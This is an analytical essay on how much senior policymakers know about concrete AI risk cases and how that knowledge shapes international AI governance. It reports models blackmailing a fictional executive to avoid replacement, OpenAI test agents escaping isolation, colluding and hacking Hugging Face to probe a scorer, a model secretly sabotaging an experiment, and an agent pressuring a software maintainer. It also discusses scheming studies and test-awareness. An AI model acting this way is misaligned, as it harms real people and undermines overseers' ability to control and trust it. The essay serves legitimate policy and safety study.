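# What heads of state, legislators and UN negotiators know about AI risk examples, and what it means for international AI governance

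## AI risk examples and how they reach senior policymakers

International AI governance, the rules, institutions and promises through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together, has so far consisted mostly of promises. Governments have issued joint statements since the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In July 2026, the UN opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all its member states, in Geneva. No treaty yet limits how capable or autonomous an AI system may become.

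There are two common explanations for this. One is that the people who would have to negotiate such a treaty know too little about the dangers to think it urgent. The other is that they know enough but their countries' interests conflict, since a state that leads in AI gives up more by accepting limits than one that trails. If ignorance is the main obstacle, telling ministers and diplomats about concrete dangers should bring agreement closer. If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, informed governments will go on refusing, and some may hear of a dangerous capability and want it for themselves.

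Negotiators can only bargain over dangers they have heard of. A diplomat who has never heard of an AI system leaving its test environment has no reason to ask for a clause requiring developers to report such escapes. A risk example is a specific, documented case of an AI system behaving dangerously, either in a test or in the world. It gives a drafter something to write down, whereas the general idea that AI may be dangerous doesn't help much. The senior policymakers who would need to know such cases are heads of state and government, ministers, national legislators, and the diplomats who negotiate for a state.

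### Levels of awareness

"Does this minister know about AI risk?" has no yes-or-no answer. There are at least four levels of awareness:

1. The minister has heard that AI may be dangerous.
2. The minister can name a case.
3. The minister knows what the case does and does not show.
4. The minister acts on it.

People do not always go through these steps in order. A minister can act on a case without understanding it well, and an official who does understand it may still do nothing. Governments can also act without seeking an agreement. One that learns of a powerful new cyber tool, for example, may ask for access to it.

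How much a policymaker needs to know depends on what they are about to sign. A declaration is a joint statement by states that creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one breaks its word. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates legal duties for the states that join it, and in most countries the legislature has to approve it. To sign a declaration that AI carries serious risks, a head of government needs to have heard little more than that it does. Treaty drafters have to define the conduct they want to forbid, decide who checks for it, and settle what counts as a breach. If they wanted to outlaw AI systems that break out of a test, they would have to decide whether the ban covers cases where the developer deliberately turned the safeguards down to see what the system could do. They could not decide that without knowing the details of an actual case.

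### The blackmail simulation

The case that policymakers have probably heard most often comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, and one finding in it spread quickly. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, reported in Fortune that in a fictional test the model often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. A month later Anthropic published the full experiment, now with 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

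The researchers had each model play "Alex", an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, they instructed it to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that the company was shifting to a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that had the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

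The researchers then closed off the alternatives. Some emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Others implied that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who might replace Kyle held the same views, so getting him fired would achieve little. This left the model to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, though none of the instructions told it to blackmail anyone. Anthropic openly acknowledged that it built the scenario to force that choice, partly because a single type of misbehaviour is easier to count and to compare between models.

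Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each version. The table gives the share of runs in which some of them attempted blackmail.

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
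| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

Blackmail rates varied widely between models, and so did the effect of removing the conflict of goals, shown in the second column. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to almost zero, while Claude Opus 4's barely changed. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Plain instructions only partly helped. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its rate from 96% to 37%.

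Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It classified the situation as real in about a fifth of 500 runs, and in those it blackmailed 55% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it classified the situation as a test. This weakens the objection that the model was only role-playing in an obviously fictional scenario, but does not rule it out, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

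The company acknowledged that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments of its models or anyone else's. It also noted that the emails put all the important clues side by side, which may have nudged the models into using them, and that its team had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail in a scenario that researchers had tuned to produce it, not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

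Anthropic wrote that it built the scenario for early warning, to find the failure in a simulation before it happens to somebody. A member of its alignment-science team gave the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus another reason, saying the exercise was meant to provide something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the remark in March.

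Despite this remark, the finding that models from several developers will blackmail under some conditions still stands, since one well-documented run is enough to prove that something can happen, and Anthropic released its code so that others could check. The remark mainly weakens the experiment as evidence of how typical the behaviour is, because a team that wants a striking result will keep the scenario that produces one, and its audience never sees the duller scenarios. It also lets a delegate from a country that distrusts American AI companies describe the best-known example of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend) as advocacy, and quote an Anthropic employee in support.

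The caveats also get lost as the story is retold. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, a commentary for the law and security site Lawfare, Salib (2025) explained that the test had closed off the model's alternatives to blackmail and warned against reading the 96% as a forecast. Yet Salib called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" and gave 79% as the rate of the best-behaved models, which is true only of the five in Anthropic's opening chart. Four of the 16 models scored 15% or lower. Salib also wrote that scenarios like this arise often in the real world because companies keep replacing models, whereas Anthropic had thought its exact scenarios unlikely to occur. Goldstein later wrote about the case in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank with many readers in foreign ministries. That article described the model as trying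 to blackmail "its creator" during a safety test and left out the invented company and the forced choice. Someone who knows only this version can name the case but would struggle to defend it to a sceptic who has read the original.

The numbers are also out of date. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 account of its safety training, reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the test, with no blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study by researchers outside the company, tested 22 models from nine developers in blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs, even after being told that no human would review their actions. But DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, still chose the lethal option every time.

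A blackmail rate of zero in testing offers only limited reassurance. In a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card that Willison also reproduced, Anthropic withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The company did not trust the model's behaviour in the test to match its behaviour in a real emergency. Anthropic has also found that training on prompts close to the test can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in newer models. In one simulated AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so. The researchers had searched for and refined these simulations because they produced failures.

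A minister who is told in late 2026 that "AI models blackmail people 96% of the time" is hearing a result about models from the first half of 2025. It would be better to tell the minister that developers can train away a known failure, that some have not done so, and that nobody can yet be sure the training works outside the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

The people in Anthropic's simulation were invented. A year later a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, harmed a real company.

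In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had cut the test environment off from the internet. To find the models' maximum ability, it had also left out some of the safeguards that protect its public products. The AI agents (copies of a model that take actions on their own) found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later and announced this on 21 July, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) brought the story to the international audience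 of the German broadcaster DW.

Fuller accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI had let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In July OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them already had an answer and expected the scorer to reject it as improperly obtained. OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scorer contained no such check. The attack on another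 firm therefore did not raise the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to join in, and a few objected to particular tactics. OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen signs of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, and that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. Given that these leaders missed a warning from inside their own company, it is unsurprising that governments learned of the danger only after the attack.

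OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It restricted access to the model mainly responsible, paused a form of training on the models it intended to release, and required monitoring of the agents' reasoning when its more capable models were used in tests of this kind. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The US Congress responded with letters, an investigation and draft bills.

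This incident is much stronger evidence than the blackmail simulation, because nobody scripted it and the victim was real. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold under the normal ChatGPT set-up, so one can read the incident as a case of careless testing. Another reading is that every new model spends its first months in this kind of internal testing, often with fewer protections than the public version will have. The second reading seems more useful to a negotiator, because it implies that rules covering only products on the market would have missed the incident.

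The outside inquiry was also limited, since OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the earlier episodes in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. They found the company forthcoming and said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Forlini (2026) was less satisfied and pointed to what OpenAI had still not disclosed, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*.

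Policymakers hear of very few of the recorded incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users had not wanted. Lynch and colleagues describe a small incident that resembles the blackmail scenario more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does. After a volunteer who maintained free software rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into reversing the decision. Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no real cases was accurate at the time, but briefings that still repeat it need updating.

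### Claude Mythos Preview

The third well-known case concerns what people might do with an AI system, rather than disobedience by the system itself. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before anyone else built a comparable model. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

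The Mythos case reached the top of government faster than either of the others. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the big banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that the Bank of Canada had also met Canadian lenders about the model, and that the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Finance ministers and central bankers then gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, but according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), concern about Mythos dominated their discussions.

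Senior finance policymakers could name Mythos as a case and were already acting on it, but they had trouble saying what it showed or what concerned them about it. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described officials who knew too little to judge how far the model went beyond the cyber risks they had been warning about for years. In a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, contrasted Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, saying that everyone knows where the strait is and how large it is, whereas Mythos was "the unknown, unknown".

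Part of the reason was that the knowledge was confined to the United States. It was unclear how much Anthropic would share with officials or banks elsewhere, and several European officials planned to use the Washington meetings to press their American counterparts for whatever they could pass on. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, was the obvious place to pool information, but it had mostly stayed out of cyber risk because some members did not want to speak openly in a group that includes China. In this case, conflicting interests were helping to keep officials ignorant, which makes it harder to choose between ignorance and interests as an explanation.

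Exploring an international framework to oversee AI had support at a meeting of G7 finance chiefs that week, but people familiar with the talks said nobody knew how to proceed. AI development continued, and by October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its vetting.

Finance ministers took up Mythos within ten days, whereas the blackmail simulation had circulated for almost a year without any comparable meeting. The most plausible explanation is that Mythos threatened something finance ministers were already responsible for. They have staff, regulators and emergency plans for a failure of the payment system, but few governments had an official whose job covered AI agents that resist replacement.

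### The channels

Most senior policymakers do not read system cards. They hear about AI risk examples from aides, committee meetings, lobbyists, official reports or the news, and each of these sources is more limited than one might expect.

Staff are the first channel to consider because they decide what other information reaches a policymaker. A British member of parliament typically has three to five staff, who also handle constituents' letters and problems, so an AI specialist among them would be unusual. American legislators have more staff but don't necessarily know more about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on a request that congressional aides keep making, "my boss wants to do something on AI". Often they have no other direction. Fellowships temporarily place technically trained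 people in congressional offices, though critics object that some of these programs have ties to the industry.

Committees can summon witnesses, which occasionally lets legislators hear in person from someone who has examined the evidence. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported plans for a closed briefing of lawmakers in September, with speakers including Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR. Evidence seldom reaches legislators more directly than this, and the briefing depended on one senator, Bernie Sanders, deciding to hold it.

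Companies get access to policymakers far more regularly. In the same month, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to urge them to pass safety legislation. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Even an accurate company briefing can be a problem. The developers also control most of the underlying information, so a legislator who wants to check a company's account usually has to ask that same company. Anthropic designed the blackmail simulation and decided who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders could study the Hugging Face incident.

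Official reports are meant to correct for this. The most important is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. The report gathers published research, assesses the strength of the evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments. This makes it one of the few sources that a diplomat from almost any country can cite without seeming to side with an American company. A UN agency has also listed cases of dangerous AI behaviour in its own report. Such reports are slow, however. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview was announced and five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

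Press coverage reaches policymakers sooner, but with less detail. "Went rogue and hacked startup" is a fair headline, but a minister who reads only that will not learn that the safeguards were turned down or why the agents did it.

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators their own technical advice. Committee heads requested studies, a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties approved them, and the office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Since 2019, a team in the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, has done part of this work, and it has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing". Germany kept its parliamentary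 office for technology assessment, which completed a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

Cost explains little of the American gap. The office cost $22 million in its last year, or about $45 million in today's dollars, which is slightly more than Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who advocates reviving the office, thinks a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year.

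## Surveys of what elected officials know about AI

A minister may follow AI closely in private, so weak channels do not prove that policymakers are ignorant. Pollsters have asked policymakers about AI in Britain and the United States, and the Zambian parliament has questioned its own members. These surveys recorded what officials think of AI or how well informed they believe they are, but none asked them to name or explain a risk example.

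### British MPs

For *MP survey 2023*, the pollster YouGov questioned 108 members of the House of Commons online between 3 and 31 May 2023. Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy and advocacy, published the results in June. It reported that 44% of the MPs felt optimistic about AI, while 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic and 29% were unsure. According to Verdict, 45% thought AI was developing too fast. Only 6% believed existing regulators had the skills to govern it.

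The 23% figure is often misreported. Appraise reported it as the share of MPs who *felt* they understood the implications. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported it as the share who "understand the full implications of the technology", which YouGov could not measure. A low figure is also hard to interpret, because an MP who has read a lot about AI might honestly deny understanding what it will do to society, and one who has read a single optimistic article might claim to understand.

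These figures date from spring 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old, the Bletchley Park summit was six months away, and none of the three cases described above had happened. A general election in July 2024 replaced about half the House. Appraise does not seem to have repeated the survey.

In January 2026 the polling company Yonder gave 102 MPs six arguments against using more AI in the UK and asked which one "would be most persuasive to MPs". Yonder ran the poll for *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo on how technology companies can win support for AI.

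| Argument against wider use of AI | Share of MPs choosing it |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states can use it | 31% |
| It outpaces regulation and may do irreversible harm in unpredictable ways | 29% |
| Middle-income jobs will disappear | 17% |
| It threatens artists and the creative industries | 10% |
| It uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% |
| It enables surveillance and reproduces bias | 5% |

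About six in ten MPs therefore chose an argument about safety or security, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests that people in Westminster already considered unpredictable, irreversible harm a reasonable worry. But MPs were guessing what would sway their colleagues, and they chose from a list of arguments, so an MP could pick the second one without having heard of a single incident.

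Yonder also asked which reassurance about AI would work best on MPs. A third chose AI supporting more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter chose human oversight of decisions. Only 12% chose Britain's leadership in international safety cooperation, for which the questionnaire gave the example of the declaration signed at Bletchley Park. MPs could choose only one answer, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would support a treaty.

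Of 502 British technology professionals polled for the same report, 75% agreed that even top decision-makers such as MPs don't really understand AI. But only 21% of the professionals correctly identified the argument that would most worry MPs, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. Their view of how well MPs understand AI may be just as poorly informed.

### How far 100 MPs can speak for 650

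Every poll of MPs rests on about 100 people. Had YouGov drawn its 108 MPs at random, the standard error of the 23% figure, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, would be:

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 108) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points

This formula assumes a very large population. Since 108 is about a sixth of the House, the sample leaves fewer MPs unaccounted for, and a correction makes the error smaller:

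√((650 − 108) / (650 − 1)) ≈ 0.91, and 4.0 × 0.91 ≈ 3.7 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 percentage points either way. So plausibly between 16% and 30% of all MPs, or about 100 to 200 people, would have said they understood AI's implications. The margin of error also makes the order of the top two worries in the Teneo poll meaningless, because 31% and 29% of 102 MPs differ by about two people. Comparisons between parties are even less reliable, because only 21 of the respondents were Conservatives.

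The margin also covers only random sampling error. MPs choose whether to answer a poll, and if those interested in AI are more willing to answer, the true level of understanding could fall outside the range. Matching the sample to the parties' seats does not fix this. Pearson and Jeffery, in *What Do British Politicians Think?*, polled 103 MPs in late 2024 on subjects other than AI. They considered the sample useful but warned that it was less robust than an ordinary poll of the public.

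### Local and state officials in the United States

The largest samples come from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. They will not negotiate treaties, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for state or federal politicians. But no one else appears to have asked so many elected officials the same questions about AI in two separate rounds.

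The survey covered 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, and each official rated ten chosen at random. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% weaker data security, 59% more political polarisation and 56% a higher chance of war between great powers. 62% also expected more innovation in the US. The questions about war and international conflict drew the most "don't know" answers, about a quarter of the total. The list did not include AI systems deceiving their users or escaping human control.

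Each official also judged five of fifteen federal policies. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, followed by retraining for workers at risk of losing jobs to automation (76%) and regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). A universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority opposed. All respondents also answered whether government should regulate AI at all, and opinion on that question shifted sharply.

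| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' views on any of the 17 specific effects or 15 policies. Officials became more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of regulating it without clearly changing their minds about which harms it would cause. Their views on some items may have shifted too little for the survey to detect, since each official saw only some of the questions and different people answered in each wave. But the pattern is consistent with officials having heard only that AI may be dangerous, which was apparently enough to raise support for regulation by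 18 points in a year.

Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed much more about what government should do. This bears on whether ignorance or conflicting interests do more to prevent agreement, because even within one country, similar views of the danger did not lead to support for the same policies.

Of the officials surveyed, 30% agreed that they would "feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI now, and just over half disagreed (the paper gives both 52% and 54%). Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so many had little reason to study the subject.

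Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported on a more recent and much smaller American poll, an anonymous survey from March 2026 that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use more of it. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans, who more often preferred to leave it to the states. Judging by the percentages, about 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans answered, so the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation at all were two people.

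### What parliaments have found out about their members

Some parliaments have started to assess what their members know about AI, usually to plan training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, describes one such assessment in *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). Zambia's National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all its MPs and staff. Of those who replied, 59% said they understood the ethical considerations around AI, 47% said they understood the privacy concerns, and 92% wanted continuous training. The assessment also found widespread misconceptions, but the IPU does not say what they were, how many people replied, or how MPs' answers differed from those of staff. The outside team that helped run the assessment later delivered the training, so it had some interest in finding that training was needed.

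Surveying only members would also miss what their advisers know, so it could understate how well equipped a legislator with a capable adviser is. At the same IPU event, a question from the Norwegian parliament raised the possibility that political advisers know far more about AI than the members they serve.

Legislators have also admitted to one another that they have gaps in their knowledge. In November 2025 more than 200 parliamentarians and staff met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss responsible AI. *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, an account by Blythyn and Price, two members of the Welsh parliament, lists as one of the main problems that members did not yet understand AI well enough to legislate on it. When the organisers polled participants about their worries, inequality, misinformation and data governance dominated the answers. In another session, participants tried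 to get past an AI model's safeguards by prompting it and saw how easily this worked. For some, this may have been their first direct experience of an AI system failing, and more memorable than a statistic. Participants had chosen to attend a conference on AI, so other legislators may well know less.

The IPU's biggest data collection, the *World e-Parliament Survey*, covers parliaments' digital technology, not what their members know about AI. Each parliament or chamber answers it as an institution. The *World e-Parliament Report 2026* covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, and preliminary results in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* put the share of parliaments using AI at 88%. A parliament that transcribes its debates with AI counts as a user even if none of its members has heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

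The IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks, and the organisation has published a brief on how parliaments can address extreme risks. It has also drawn parliaments' attention to a 2025 campaign for a binding agreement on red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that states would prohibit. The IPU believes elected representatives have to help decide where those lines are drawn. It would be useful to know how many of them could describe a case that a red line would cover.

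### Feeling informed and being informed

All the figures above on how well officials understand AI are self-ratings, which are a poor guide to knowledge. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan to rate themselves on 15 statements, such as being able to tell AI devices from other devices, and then to answer 25 multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, with some teachers overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a similar test, cites several earlier studies in which perceived and actual knowledge were weakly correlated or unrelated.

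In late 2011, interviewers asked 97 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin, which is 25%. Masters's *Behind the numbers* explains that the Royal Statistical Society had the question put to 101 MPs a decade later, online and with slightly different wording. The Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 40% to 52%. The Society called this a likely improvement, although with samples this small, a 12-point difference is just within the margin of error.

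Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?* also reports that about 75% of MPs in the earlier survey felt confident dealing with numbers. If the same 97 people answered both questions, at least a third of the MPs were confident and still got the coin question wrong. On AI, modest MPs could instead know more than they admit. The 23% in the Appraise survey could therefore overestimate or underestimate real understanding, and nothing in the survey shows which.

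The coin question shows that about 100 MPs will answer a test question. A pollster could ask them to name, without prompting, any incident in which an AI system behaved dangerously. Those who mentioned the blackmail simulation could then be asked whether the company in it was real and whether the researchers had left the model any harmless way to reach its goal. Adding an invented incident to a list of real ones would show how many MPs claim to recognise incidents that never happened. No existing survey distinguishes MPs who can only name a case from those who also know what it shows, as this one would. For now, the available substitutes are estimates by people who brief lawmakers and counts of what legislators say in public.

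### Heads of state and diplomats

There is no known survey of heads of state or UN delegates on AI risk. A foreign ministry may have questioned its own diplomats without publishing the answers, but outsiders would find such a survey hard to run. The UN has only 193 member states, so even a breakdown by region and country size could identify respondents, and a leader who feared this would have little reason to admit ignorance. An aide might well answer on the leader's behalf. Diplomats speak for their governments, so they could reply with the official position or ask their capital for instructions. They would also find it awkward to admit during a negotiation that they don't know what a proposed clause refers to.

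Even a good response rate to a survey of governments would not settle much, because no other country can stand in for the United States or China in a treaty on advanced AI. If 150 governments replied and those two did not, the survey would miss the two whose knowledge matters most. This is less of a problem in a poll of MPs, where each member has one vote and one MP can roughly stand in for another.

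## Reports from people who brief lawmakers on AI risk

People who brief lawmakers on AI risk learn things a poll would miss, such as which questions lawmakers ask and where they stop following an explanation. The largest set of accounts of these briefings comes from ControlAI, a British non-profit that has briefed several hundred lawmakers. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

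One of its policy advisers, García Martínez, wrote *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Another eight meetings were with staff alone.

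### What British parliamentarians knew

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had occasionally used ChatGPT or a similar tool for basic tasks, such as help with a speech, but had little other experience with AI. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Few staff followed the wider debate, mostly because small teams had no time for it.

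The estimate is one adviser's impression from conversation, not a test result. It roughly fits the 2023 YouGov poll, in which 23% of MPs felt they understood AI's implications, though the two measure different things. An organisation whose purpose is to inform lawmakers has a reason to see them as uninformed. But García Martínez at first sought out parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which would have made the group better informed than Parliament as a whole.

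The mistaken beliefs that came up in the meetings are more useful than the percentage. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Most software does what its programmers wrote, so it is natural to assume that this behavior was programmed too, but that assumption would lead to bad law. A legislator who believed it might ban companies from building deceptive systems, and a company whose model had learned to deceive during training could truthfully say it had never built one.

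Some people also assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez would explain that a system only has to work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own goal. A legislator who believes that scheming requires consciousness can dismiss every risk example, because nobody can show that the model was conscious.

Another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, adding, "That is what boards are for!" When García Martínez's colleagues heard claims like this, they asked whether boards always work perfectly, and most people quickly conceded that they do not. The Hugging Face attack is now a better answer, because OpenAI's leaders had signs of trouble but did not understand them.

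### What worked in the meetings

García Martínez had the most success when he said who was worried before explaining why. Simply claiming that AI might cause extinction invited the question "How so?", which a campaigner has little authority to answer. So the briefers opened with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read. Some parliamentarians then objected that company bosses were exaggerating to attract investment. The briefers replied that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

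To explain how a model can misbehave without instructions, the briefers used the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Developers feed data to a network, which learns patterns from it, and looking inside the finished network reveals little about how it works. The briefers also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. Lawmakers usually understood the comparison, though the conversation sometimes drifted to the subject of bridges. They also responded well to opinion polls and newspaper cuttings, and often asked to keep the cuttings.

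Risk examples came up in discussions of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. García Martínez relied on a December 2024 study by the testing group Apollo Research, which found that leading models would sometimes scheme against their developers to reach a goal. A video of under two minutes and an article in The Times made the study easier to present. García Martínez thought such examples helped people who had been unimpressed by their own experience of AI, "even if only partially".

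The 70 meetings are weak evidence of how much risk examples influence lawmakers, because each parliamentarian heard the names, comparisons, polls and perhaps the Apollo study in a single sitting, and nobody varied the mix to see which part mattered. Only a randomised test, of the kind researchers have run on other subjects, can separate their effects. The meetings also ended just before Anthropic published the blackmail finding, so they provide no evidence of how lawmakers react to any of the three best-known cases.

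ControlAI deliberately kept its pitch simple. García Martínez advised against dense technical detail because a parliamentarian who cannot repeat an argument to colleagues and constituents will be reluctant to make it in public. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but a lawmaker may leave a successful briefing able to say that eminent people are worried, and perhaps to name a case, without knowing what the case does and does not show.

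### The statement and its signatories

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to support a short statement. Signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a priority. They say that specialised AI helps growth and public services, but that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They add that Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping a promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

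The statement commits signatories to less than the campaign's name for it might suggest. It mentions "extinction" only when reporting what other people have said. Signatories themselves endorse the claim about security and the call for British regulation. The statement doesn't propose a ban or a treaty, or mention any incident, so an MP could sign it in good faith and later oppose an international agreement without contradiction. Signing it still means something, because staff and MPs who saw the wording early on predicted that nobody would.

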